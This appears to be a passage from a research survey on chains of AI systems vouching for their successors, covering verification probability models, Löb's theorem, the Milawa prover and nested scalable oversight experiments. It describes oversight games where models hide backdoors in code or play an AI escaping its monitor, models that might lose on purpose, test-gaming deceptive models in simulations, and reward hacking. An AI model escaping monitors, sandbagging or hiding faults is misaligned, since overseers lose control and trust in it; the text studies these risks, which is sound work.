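Shared blind spots also weaken the audited chain, though slowly. Suppose that 2 per cent of new faults are invisible to the auditors and that successors inherit them. Over 200 generations the probability of soundness falls to 0.93 instead of staying at 0.96. By then about half of the unsound systems have an invisible fault, because the auditors have been removing the others. As the chain grows, anyone relying on the audit record would increasingly overestimate the chain's soundness.

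### A chain and a web of cross-checks

Verifiers can also check one another across generations and across separate lines of development, forming a web rather than a chain. Mathematical proofs have this structure. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) starts from Hume's problem that if each step has a one in a thousand chance of error, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely to fail than not. But most proofs reach the same claims by several routes. If each step has a 1 per cent error rate, a single ten-step argument fails 9.6 per cent of the time, while two independent five-step arguments for the same conclusion both fail only 0.24 per cent of the time.

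One study examined forty-eight proofs written with Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and four works by human authors, including Euclid's geometry. Support along any single path weakens with distance, but the number of paths can grow fast enough to make up for this. In the study's model, belief in most of the final theorems exceeded 0.98 at an error rate of 1 per cent per step. This compensation depends on the shape of the network and cannot happen in a simple line of claims.

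For networks in which each claim has two "parents", Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2012), in *Fractal Patterns in Reasoning*, found that the probabilities follow the rule behind the Mandelbrot set, the best-known fractal, because the equation for each step contains the square of the previous probability. For AI systems, let two verifiers judge each successor, and let m be the probability that the successor is sound if exactly one of them is. If p is the probability that each verifier is sound, independently of the other, the successor is sound with probability

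αp² + 2mp(1 − p) + β(1 − p)².

If α is 0.99, β is 0 and m is 0.9, meaning that a sound verifier usually prevails over an unsound partner, the web settles at 0.988. A single chain with the same α and β falls to zero. The web also falls to zero if m is one half or less. Two verifiers therefore help most when a sound one can block an unsound candidate that its partner has approved.

The equation assumes that the two verifiers have no ancestors in common. A chain of ten generations would then need 1,024 first systems, which no laboratory will build. A more realistic arrangement has two lines of systems, in which both members of each pair judge the next pair. With the same figures, the probability of soundness takes about 2,000 generations to halve, compared with 69 for a single chain, because soundness is lost permanently only when both systems fail together. If one failure in five affects both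 lines at once, the probability halves in about 300 generations.

In a web, evidence can also flow backwards. A later and more capable system can re-examine the verdicts of earlier ones, just as a mathematician's confidence in a theorem lends some support to the steps of its proof. Viteri and DeDeo found that if support from the conclusion becomes too strong relative to support from the premises, the conclusion stops depending on the proof, and overall certainty can fall. Disbelief also spreads through a web as easily as belief, although grouping the claims into tightly connected modules helps to contain it. Their model describes how confident a reasoner becomes, whether or not the claims are true. A web of AI verifiers with the same blind spot could therefore reach near certainty about an unsound system, and would do so faster than a chain.

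## Formal proof when a system must vouch for its successor

Each step between AI generations can go wrong, so α stays below 1, and the probability of soundness either falls or levels off below 1. Formal proof might remove that chance of error. If every system could prove its successor sound, α would be 1, and a chain that began with a sound system would remain sound at any length. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explored this idea in 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, and found that a theorem of mathematical logic is an obstacle to it.

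### Löb's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a machine can check every step of a proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which deals with the whole numbers. Because one can code formulas and proofs as numbers, some sentences of PA are about PA's own proofs. One of them amounts to "if PA proves that 3 × 5 = 56, then 3 × 5 = 56". PA cannot prove this sentence, although mathematicians who trust PA believe it because they are confident that PA does not prove 3 × 5 = 56.

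Martin Löb explained why in 1955. According to his theorem, if PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", then PA also proves S. A proof of the sentence above would therefore yield a proof that 3 × 5 = 56, making PA inconsistent. PA can prove that its own proofs of a sentence are correct only if it can prove the sentence itself.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if PA proves L, then S". Suppose PA proves L. PA can check that proof, so it also proves "PA proves L", and from this and L it derives S. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves L, then PA proves S". Now suppose PA also proves "if PA proves S, then S". Together these imply "if PA proves L, then S", which is equivalent to L. So PA proves L, and therefore S.

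Extra axioms only move the problem to a stronger system. Adding to PA every sentence of the form "if PA proves S, then S" gives PA+1, which can vouch for PA. But Löb's theorem also applies to PA+1, so PA+1 cannot vouch for itself.

### Approving a successor that reasons in the same way

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that an agent tiles if it approves building agents much like itself, which in turn approve building others like themselves. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that in a purely logical setting, an agent trusts its successors if it can prove that all their conclusions will be true.

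Suppose an AI system acts only after proving in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor with the same rule. It can prove that the successor will act only when PA proves the action safe. To conclude that the action is safe, it must also prove "if PA proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for actions it has not yet examined. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. Because of this limit, known as the Löbian obstacle, the system would have to examine all the successor's actions in advance, but a more capable successor is useful largely because its maker cannot do that.

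The simplest way around this problem is to give the successor a weaker proof system. A system that reasons in PA+10 can approve a successor that reasons in PA+9, and so on for ten generations, until one reasons in plain PA and can approve only something weaker. Every approval in the chain is certain, but each generation can prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of what a developer wants.

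Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this loss of strength, but considered them only partial solutions. They left open how a system that reasons with probabilities should judge a successor. Soares (2014) describes another partial solution in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*. Some proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if they can prove that their environment has certain convenient properties. Soares shows that causal graphs, which represent how some events influence others, have these properties when they are structured in a particular way.

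### The thesis advisor's theorem

The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed changing the rule for action instead, an idea that *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a post by Benja Fallenstein, explains. The system may take an action once it has proved that the action is safe, or that its safety is provable, or that it is provable that its safety is provable, and so on. Suppose the system comes across a theorem-proving program that is displaying a lemma, A, and establishes that the program proves theorems correctly in PA. Löb's theorem prevents it from concluding that A is true, but it can conclude that A is provable. If it can also prove that A makes an action safe, it can prove that the action's safety is provable. That is enough under Weaver's rule, so neither program has to use a weaker proof system.

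The difficulty returns if the other program also follows Weaver's relaxed standard. When that program displays a lemma, the system can conclude only that there is a proof, or a proof that a proof exists, or so on through some unknown number of levels. It cannot use the lemma unless the program also displays how many levels there are.

Fallenstein defends this apparent pedantry with a story. A young mathematician cites a surprising theorem that she heard from her thesis advisor. She has established that her advisor uses exactly the same system of reasoning and states only claims the advisor has checked. The advisor heard the theorem from her own advisor, who heard it from his, and so on forever, because the story's world has no beginning. Each of them carefully checked how the previous one reasons. The young mathematician insists that infinitely many people have proved the theorem, all in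 slightly different ways, but nobody has ever worked through a proof of the theorem itself.

Advisors who reason like this could accept anything, including 0 = 1, so a consistent system must rule out their reasoning. Löb's theorem does this by requiring each advisor to use a weaker system than her student. Fallenstein is fairly sure, but has not formally proved, that the line of advisors must then end after finitely many steps at someone who proved the theorem directly. Weaver's numbers also make the line end, without changing anyone's system. An advisor who relies on a lemma with the number 1,584 must pass it on with at least 1,585, so the numbers fall as one goes back, until the line reaches someone who proved the lemma.

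Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that the problem arises only in infinite worlds and that ours is probably finite. But ordinary mathematics can describe infinite worlds, so a formal system that let the advisors succeed in them would contain a contradiction and could prove false statements about our world too.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg's bacteria also have an endless line of ancestors, but their chain gives a definite probability because the mutation can enter the line at any generation. An advisor in the story accepts the theorem if and only if her own advisor did, so α is 1 and β is 0, and the endless chain leaves the probability undetermined. If one advisor in a hundred checked the theorem herself and reported any failure, the chance that none of the last 500 had checked it would be below 1 per cent. One reader of the post similarly suggested that recipients demand the actual proof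 every so many steps.

Another reader suggested that the first advisor prove all her theorems and that each later advisor trust the previous one by axiom. This works for trusting one's ancestors. In a chain of AI generations, though, each system must trust a successor that does not yet exist, and the aim is to do this for an unlimited number of generations.

### Milawa

Jared Davis built a working chain of verifiers, with a proof at every link, for his 2009 doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. His program, Milawa, is a theorem prover, which helps people construct formal proofs and checks them. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how it works.

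Milawa's kernel, the small core on which everything else depends, is 1,700 lines of code in the programming language Lisp. The first 800 lines are a proof checker that accepts only proofs written out in full using the most basic rules of Milawa's logic. These proofs can be enormously long, since even getting from "A or B" to "B or A" takes three lines. With a checker that allowed larger steps, proofs could be much shorter, but the checker would be more complicated and so more likely to contain mistakes.

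The kernel therefore has a command that replaces its checker with a new one. The current checker must first accept a proof that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, there is a fully detailed proof of that formula that the original checker would accept. Davis and Myreen call this the fidelity claim. Milawa goes through ten replacements, from Level 1 to Level 11. Level 2 adds 26 simple logical rules, such as swapping the two sides of an "or", and Level 3 adds rules about equality and basic functions. Later levels can split a problem into cases or rewrite a formula using known equations, and Level 11 can apply a whole series of proof strategies in one step.

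Davis and Myreen measured the benefit by building the same moderately difficult proof for each level:

| Level of the checker | Size of the proof (million memory cells) | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 4 | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 9 | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | 3 minutes |

The attempt to build a Level 1 version failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Verifying all the levels took 13,563 theorems, whose proofs fill 8.4 gigabytes.

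Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the fidelity claim states only that the original checker could also have accepted anything the new checker accepts, not that all of it is true. All the levels can therefore prove the same theorems, but the higher ones need shorter proofs. Moore emphasises in *Milawa* that nobody has to produce the detailed Level 1 proof, because Davis has proved that it exists. In effect, the kernel acts on a proof that a proof exists, as Weaver's rule allows. Milawa also meets Fallenstein's requirement that the passing of responsibility must end somewhere, because the lowest-level checker examines every step itself.

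Justification does not decay along Milawa's chain, because each fidelity claim guarantees that the new checker is as good as the original. If Level 1 accepts only true statements, so does Level 11. But every later level still depends on Level 1, so a fault there could affect them all.

### Trusting the first checker

*A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) sets three conditions for trusting a computer-checked proof: guarding against mistakes by the computer, having confidence in the logic, and believing that the program accepts only theorems. Davis and Magnus Myreen later addressed all three for Milawa using a separate theorem prover, HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic leads only to true statements, that the kernel follows this logic, and that Jitawa, a system they wrote to run the kernel, executes it correctly. The last proof covered 8,200 lines of machine code. So Milawa running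 on Jitawa either prints only true formulas or stops with an error message.

A program that always stopped with an error message would also satisfy that theorem. To rule this out, Davis and Myreen ran Milawa through its whole sequence of levels, which took five days. A system that does nothing useful may be easy to prove safe, so a developer would need to check separately that the system works.

HOL4 could prove Milawa sound because its logic is stronger than Milawa's. John Harrison had faced the same need for a stronger logic when verifying HOL Light, a relative of HOL4. He used HOL Light with an extra axiom to prove ordinary HOL Light consistent, and used ordinary HOL Light to prove the consistency of a version with one axiom removed. Formal proof can therefore support the first checker, but only by relying on a stronger system, which also needs support.

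Davis and Myreen's work also uncovered two minor bugs in the kernel, although Davis had tried to make the code obviously correct and many careful people had read it. Both were visible in the printed text of his dissertation. Neither seems to allow Milawa to prove anything false, but they show that careful human reading is weak evidence of correctness, even for a short program.

Davis and Myreen list what a determined sceptic could still doubt. HOL4, or the software and hardware it ran on, might have a fault. Their model of the processor might not match a real one. The operating system almost certainly contains bugs. They might also have misdefined what it means for a formula of Milawa's logic to be true, in which case HOL4 would have correctly proved the wrong theorem. Milawa took them about four person-years. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* describes a later project that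 verified a version of HOL Light down to its machine code. That proof also used HOL4, so the same doubts apply.

### Claims that verification is impossible

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2017 that we can trust a proof only as much as we trust whatever checked it, and that each checker needs another checker, without end. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* credits him with applying the term "unverifiability" to advanced AI, but describes his use of it as informal. His regress shows that we can't be absolutely certain, because any checker, human or machine, may malfunction, but not that our confidence must stay low. Yampolskiy accepts that more checking makes a correct result more probable, so calling AI unverifiable on these grounds means using "verify" only for certainty.

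The 2026 paper argues from theorems, starting with Rice's theorem (1953), under which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a program counts as well-behaved only if it gives certain correct answers. For any computation, one can write a program that runs it and then gives those answers. The program is well-behaved only if the computation finishes, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can always tell whether a computation will finish.

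Real computers are finite, so in principle one could test a fixed system on every possible input. The paper accepts this but adds that the search may take impossibly long. For example, a language model that reads up to 1,000 word-pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs of maximum length. The paper also states that no algorithm can settle the question for all finite machines at once.

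These results prove that no efficient verifier can give the right verdict on every possible system, but a laboratory has to judge only the systems it builds, and it can reject any it cannot verify. Rice's theorem allows a verifier that never approves a bad system, provided that it also rejects some good ones. The loss from rejecting them may be large, but the theorem does not measure it.

The paper also applies Rice's theorem to self-modifying systems, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This doesn't follow, because a particular system may still have a proof even though no algorithm can predict for every system whether its safety will survive the next modification. Davis and Myreen's theorem covers every checker that anyone could install in Milawa, including ones nobody has written yet. Milawa is a narrow program,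 and the paper says that its result may not apply to a system restricted to certain kinds of modification, but that this restriction would limit self-improvement. Its theorems don't show by how much.

The paper's result about supervisory towers holds only if the supervisors modify themselves, and a laboratory could instead keep a verifier unchanged while it works. The paper also claims that an adequate supervisor must be at least as expressive as the system it supervises. But checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and Davis and Myreen point out that a small, simple program can check the output of a large, unreliable one. The paper answers that a system that must prove each action safe could not take safe actions whose proofs are too complex to check.

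Its most useful result for developers concerns verifiers that test a system on a finite set of inputs at each stage. The paper constructs a series of systems that pass every test at every stage, yet always behave badly on inputs outside the tested set. Passing a growing set of tests therefore does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. The construction requires each system's behaviour to fit the tests exactly, and it applies to verifiers that look only at behaviour, not at code. The paper leaves open the empirical question of whether a real system would evolve this way.

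### From code to aims

Davis could state exactly what each of Milawa's checkers should do, which was to accept only theorems of one logic, and people had written every line of the checkers for that purpose. Neither is true of a trained AI model. Engineers could perhaps verify the program that runs the model, as Davis and Myreen verified Jitawa, but this would show only that the computer does the model's arithmetic correctly. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers produced by training, none of which anyone chose for a stated purpose.

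No one has a formula for good aims, and a proof that an action is safe also needs a description of the world in which the action takes place. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that traditional models of rational action treat an agent as separate from an environment that it can model in every detail. A real agent is part of its environment, must use models small enough to fit inside itself, and must reason about itself as a physical thing. Any proof it gives about a successor is therefore about a simplified world, and may not hold in the real one if the simplification leaves out something important. Davis and Myreen's proof also relied on a model, but theirs was of a processor, which is far easier to describe than the world.

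Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. In practice, researchers who build self-improving systems mostly rely on test scores. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues discuss coding agents that edit their own code. Existing methods favour the versions that do best on programming benchmarks, on the assumption that these will also lead to better later versions. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. The finding concerns ability, not aims, but it suggests that a good score for one generation is weak evidence about its descendants.

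For AI verifiers, the closest equivalent to Milawa's fidelity claim would be that the people who examined the first system would, given enough time, have approved any successor that the latest system approves. Davis could prove his fidelity claims because the original checker's exact definition determines what it accepts. Nobody has such a definition of what those people would approve.

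## Estimated success rates for step-by-step oversight

A developer who cannot prove that each link in a chain of AI verifiers holds can still try to measure how often links hold. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having language models play games in which one model tries to get away with something and another, usually weaker, tries to stop it. They used the results to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next. They wanted figures because other dangerous technologies have them, while most earlier claims about nested oversight included no numbers. American nuclear reactors, for example, must keep the frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 per year.

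### Ratings for guards and opponents

Engels and colleagues call the overseeing model the Guard and the model it oversees the Houdini, which is the guard's opponent. They had every guard play every opponent many times and recorded how often the guard won. They then converted these win rates into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If the guard's rating is G and the opponent's is H, then

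P(guard wins) = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The win rate depends only on the difference between the ratings. Two players with equal ratings each win half their games. A guard 400 points ahead wins about 91 per cent of games, and a guard 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent.

Each model gets two ratings for each game, one as guard and one as opponent, because it may be better at catching deception than at deceiving. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They admit that this measure is imperfect and may partly reflect what people like.

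They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below a certain level of ability, a model can't play at all, so a little more ability makes no difference. Above that level, skill rises with ability, and they treated the rise as a straight line. A slope of 1 means that 100 more points of general ability bring 100 more points of skill, and a slope of zero means that they bring none. Skill levels off once the model plays as well as the game allows. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw.

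To test this, they chose a game with a known winning strategy. Two players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings showed all three stages, with some irregularities among the weaker models.

### Four games

The main experiments used 14 models, with general ratings from 1,103 (a small version of Llama 3.2) to 1,377 (ChatGPT-4o). Engels and colleagues ran most of these experiments between February and April 2025.

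The first game was Mafia, in which five villagers, acting as the guards, try to identify one secret enemy. The enemy eliminates a villager each night, and by day everyone talks and votes on whom to expel. Skill rose with general ability in both roles, but faster for the villagers, so extra ability helped detection more than deception. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao and Vats, 2026) compares 35 Mafia games played by GPT-4o with 28 played by people. The paper's automatic detector identified the mafia less accurately in the GPT-4o games, so people may be easier to catch than language models. The comparison doesn't measure how skill in either role changes with general ability, but it is a reason not to assume that Mafia is easy for guards.

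In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge, who is the guard, picks a side. Judges performed better as their general ability increased, but debaters did not. Engels and colleagues expected this because the two debaters work against each other. The pattern was similar on three of the four question sets, but on the fourth, which had yes-or-no questions, neither role improved much.

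In Backdoor Code, the opponent tries to hide a fault in a working program, and the guard reviews the program. Guards started well ahead, but opponents' skill rose much faster with ability. More capable opponents were better at producing faults that worked, but guards were no less likely to spot those faults than working faults by weaker models. The opponents' faster improvement therefore comes from programming competence, and it may not continue. Once nearly every fault works, opponents can improve their results only by hiding faults better, and in these experiments that skill did not rise with ability.

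The last game, Wargames, is a role-play about a fictional company close to building very advanced AI. One model plays the company's AI and tries to escape, another plays the monitor that tries to contain it, and a third, the narrator, decides what happens and, after five simulated months, whether the AI escaped. Models with greater general ability did better as the monitor, but results for the escaping AI stayed mostly constant, perhaps because all the models used similar strategies. In 12 per cent of the transcripts, the narrator made the target of the AI's manipulation a scientist named Dr Anya Sharma, a character who also exists on a chat website. The game measures how well models write plans that convince the narrator, which may have little to do with how well they could carry them out.

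Engels and colleagues conclude from these results that oversight methods should give the guard an advantage at the start and make its skill rise faster with general ability than its opponent's.

### Multiplying the steps

The model of nested oversight begins with a trusted guard and a much stronger target, the system people eventually want to oversee. The general gap, A, is the difference in general ability between them. The domain gap, D, is how far the target's skill as an opponent exceeds the first guard's skill as a guard. The developer divides the general gap into n equal steps, so the first guard oversees a model A/n points above it in general ability. If the guard wins, the model it oversaw becomes the guard for the next step, and so on up to the target.

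All n steps must succeed, so the overall success rate is the product of the steps' success rates. This calculation sets β to zero, so a failure at any step is final.

When both slopes are 1, every step is equally hard. A guard facing an opponent of the same general ability would lead it by A − D points of skill. The actual opponent is A/n points more able, which reduces the lead to A − D − A/n. The chance that all n steps succeed is then

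(1 + 10^((D − A + A/n)/400))^(−n).

Suppose the general gap is 1,200 and the domain gap is 0. The target is then far more capable than the first guard overall, but only as good at escaping as the guard is at catching it. The formula gives these results.

| Number of steps | Guard's lead at each step (Elo points) | Chance that a given step fails | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50.0% |
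| 2 | 600 | 3.1% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 800 | 0.99% | 97.1% |
| 7 | 1,029 | 0.27% | 98.1% |
| 20 | 1,140 | 0.14% | 97.2% |
| 100 | 1,188 | 0.11% | 89.8% |

Adding one intermediate model greatly improves the guards' chances. Without it, the first guard and its opponent are equally skilled at the game. With it, each guard's opponent is only 600 points more able in general. Because a guard has a 1,200-point lead in this game over an opponent of equal general ability, each guard wins 97 per cent of the time.

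Adding steps helps less and less, because the guard's lead cannot exceed 1,200 points however small the steps are. Even at that lead, the guard fails about one time in a thousand on each step. Going from seven steps to twenty roughly halves the chance that a given step fails but nearly triples the number of steps that can fail. With a hundred steps, at least one fails about one time in ten.

When failures are rare, the chance that at least one of n steps fails is roughly n times the chance that a single step fails, which here gives n × 0.001 × 10^(3/n). This is smallest when n = A × ln(10)/400, where A is the gap and ln is the natural logarithm. For a gap of 1,200, n is 6.9, so the best number of steps is seven. Engels and colleagues derive the same expression for games that strongly favour the guard. It amounts to one step for every 174 points of general ability.

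The model has a best number of steps only because it assumes that failure is permanent. Suppose instead that a wrongly trusted system had a 20 per cent chance (an invented figure) of being followed by a sound one. The probability that the target is sound would then be 99.0 per cent after seven steps and 99.3 per cent after twenty, and it would keep rising towards 99.5 per cent as the steps became smaller. A developer who expects mistakes to be correctable therefore has a reason to take smaller steps than the model's optimum.

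### When extra steps only hurt

Smaller steps don't help if the opponent is stronger than a guard of the same general ability. With a general gap of 400, a domain gap of 600 and slopes of 1 again, oversight succeeds 3.1 per cent of the time with one step, 0.8 per cent with two and 0.2 per cent with three. An opponent with the same general ability as the guard would still have a 200-point lead in skill, so the guard would win only 24 per cent of games. Shrinking the steps can't raise a step's success rate above that, and each added step is another game that the guard will probably lose.

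Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best when a guard and opponent of equal ability are evenly matched, and also when the game is extremely hard for the guard. Their calculations suggested that it is also best in between. With slopes of 1, expanding the nth power in the formula shows that one step is always best when D is at least A.

For a fixed domain gap, a larger general gap makes nested oversight easier, which seems paradoxical. In this comparison, the target's skill at the game stays the same while its general ability rises, so a given gain in general ability must add less skill, and the intermediate opponents are weaker. In practice, a more able target is usually also more skilled at the game, so the domain gap grows with the general gap. In the four games, the estimated success rate generally fell as the general gap widened.

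### Estimates for the four games

To apply the model, Engels and colleagues assumed that every guard and opponent lies exactly on the fitted line for its game and that skill never levels off. They then looked for the number of steps, up to twenty, that gave the highest success rate. These are the results for a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | Guard's skill as ability rises | Opponent's skill as ability rises | Estimated success |
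|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's estimated success rate of 51.7 per cent is much higher than the other games' rates but hardly better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, a guard who played at random would almost never win. The estimate for Debate stays near 50 per cent as the gap widens because stronger debaters are no harder to judge than weaker ones. A single step to a distant target therefore lowers the success rate little more than a step to a near one.

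Wargames has the lowest estimated success rate, even though its guards improve faster than their opponents. If the opponents' skill barely improves, the size of the gap can't explain the low estimate, and the first guard probably plays the game badly. Faster improvement helps only guards that get through the early steps. For Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rises with the gap because later guards have a growing advantage. For Backdoor Code, two steps are best in a middle range of gaps. Above that range, one step is best again because the opponents' faster improvement has overtaken the guards' early lead.

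*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the team's summary for a wider audience, adds that success in these games falls towards zero once the gap exceeds about 1,000 points, and calls for games that favour the guard more.

These estimates are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The most and least able models in the experiments were only 274 points apart, so no guard faced an opponent 400 points above it. Every figure in the table depends on extending straight lines beyond the data, although Engels and colleagues expect skill to level off eventually. For Backdoor Code in particular, the true rate could be well above 10 per cent if the opponents' steep improvement ends.

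### The control half-life

A developer would presumably have to repeat nested oversight for each new generation of very capable systems. Engels and colleagues write p for the probability that powerful AI escapes human control in one such attempt. They call it the Compton constant, after an apocryphal story that the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test because he put the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere below three in 100,000.

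If attempts take place at regular intervals of length τ (tau), and any failure means permanent loss of control, then the probability of still having control after a time t is (1 − p)^(t/τ). The control half-life is the time at which this probability reaches one half:

τ × log(1/2)/log(1 − p).

If p is 2 per cent, close to the best result in the worked example, the half-life is 34 intervals, which is 34 years if the attempts are annual and less than three years if they are monthly. With the estimates for a 400-point gap, the half-life is about one interval for Debate and about a third of an interval for Mafia. The same formula gives the half-life of any chain with a constant α and a β of zero.

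Treating failure as final is more plausible here than inside a single chain. A laboratory may still withdraw a mistaken certificate if the system has not yet done harm, but it may have no way to recover a system that has escaped. Assuming a constant p is harder to defend because, under the model, p will usually rise if each attempt concerns a more capable target. Engels and colleagues point out that a developer or government can also lengthen the half-life by spacing out the attempts.

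### How far the evidence supports the model

Engels and colleagues ran single games between pairs of models and calculated the outcomes of further steps, and they list this among the limits of their work. No model that a guard had approved went on to act as the next guard. The calculation also treats winning a game as equivalent to making the opponent trustworthy. A villager who exposes the mafia, for example, would still have to turn that enemy into a reliable ally before the next step could begin.

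The multiplication also assumes that each step's outcome is independent of the one before. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that carry out long tasks, describes independent errors at each step as a useful but unconfirmed starting assumption. It presents evidence that failures cluster at particular stages of a task and show warning signs beforehand. That evidence concerns steps within one agent's work, which may not resemble generations of models, but the same caution about assuming independence seems right.

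Dependence between steps could raise or lower the success rate, which was 98.1 per cent for the seven-step chain. If all the failures had one common cause, so that either every guard failed or none did, the chain would succeed 99.7 per cent of the time, because it would have one chance to fail instead of seven. If instead each promotion left a slight flaw, so that every guard played 100 points worse relative to its opponent than the one before it, the rate would fall to 83 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues also note that existing proposals such as debate have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same errors. A developer who judged each step from overlapping evidence would probably be too confident in all of them.

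High success rates are also hard to confirm. The seven-step chain needs guards that win 99.7 per cent of their games. In Wargames, each pair of models played 50 games, and a guard with a true failure rate of 2 per cent would still have a 36 per cent chance of winning all 50. A seven-step chain of such guards would succeed only 87 per cent of the time.

The estimates are pessimistic in one respect, because Engels and colleagues instructed the opponents to deceive. Each figure is therefore the chance of success against a model that is trying to win. If only one new model in ten were hostile, and guards stopped half of the hostile ones, a step would go wrong 5 per cent of the time. But prompted deception may be a poor imitation of real deception. A model with a hidden objective might wait for a better opportunity or lose a game on purpose, while a model told to deceive for a few rounds has no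 reason to do either. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to behave adversarially, but many of the models they used were proprietary.

Their models date mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and several newer studies have tested single steps with stronger models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a weaker model judged whether a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems were correct. In some trials a critic, also a stronger model, agreed or disagreed with the answer before the judge decided. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, mainly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers.

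The difference in general ability did not predict which pairings would benefit. In one successful pairing, the stronger model solved 74 per cent of the problems on its own and the judge solved 65 per cent. In one that gained nothing, the figures were 65 and 52 per cent. The outcome depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge checked the critic's objections or just repeated them. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Still, the nested model relies on a single scale of general ability, which may leave out what decides whether a step succeeds.

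The first step of a real chain may differ from the rest, because the first guard is probably a person. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about science and technology in front of human and AI judges. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, but hearing from a single adviser did not help them. Among AI judges without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Results from human judges may therefore be a poor guide to the later steps, where the judges are models.

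Human checkers are also unreliable in some settings. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026), people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Two simple methods for helping them brought no overall advantage, though Recchia and colleagues caution that this is weak evidence about more elaborate methods.

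Engels and colleagues wanted others to repeat their measurements in realistic settings, such as model training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) takes a step in that direction by using debate while a model learns from another model's ratings, where the learner may find ways to earn high ratings without doing the task well. With a deliberately weakened judge, a critique of the learner's answer improved the results, and a reply to the critique improved them further. With a standard judge, the reply added nothing in preliminary tests. Elasky and colleagues also found that replies made no difference, but they tested finished models, not models in training. If the result with the weakened judge holds more widely, a longer exchange can partly make up for a weak guard, and the success rate of a step depends on the method of oversight as well as on the two models.

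Few studies examine whole chains. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed real models through ten generations, without any oversight, to see whether a trait passes from one to the next. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) simulates populations of models selected by tests over many generations. Many populations ended up with deceptive models that scored well on the tests but had little real value. Populations stayed aligned when the evaluators improved and the tests adapted at the same time. In nested oversight, the guards improve automatically because each approved model replaces a weaker one, but Engels and colleagues keep the game the same at every step. The simulation suggests that the game would have to change as well.

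## Experiments on inherited flaws and shared mistakes

To use the formula for a chain, a laboratory needs values of α and β. If it adds verifiers, it also needs to know how often they make the same mistake. Oversight games measure how often one model catches another at a single step. Other experiments give a model a known flaw, train a second model on its output and check whether the second model has the flaw too. For that kind of flaw, β is zero if the flaw always reappears and higher if it sometimes disappears.

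### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers increasingly train new models on text that older models wrote, so an older model can affect a newer one before the newer one judges anything. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass between models this way even when the text is unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment. The experimenters instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and think about them all the time, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction, but it may now name the cat more often when someone asks for its favourite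 animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model from Alibaba. Researchers mostly study animal preferences because these are harmless and easy to count, so most of the evidence is about tastes rather than hidden aims.

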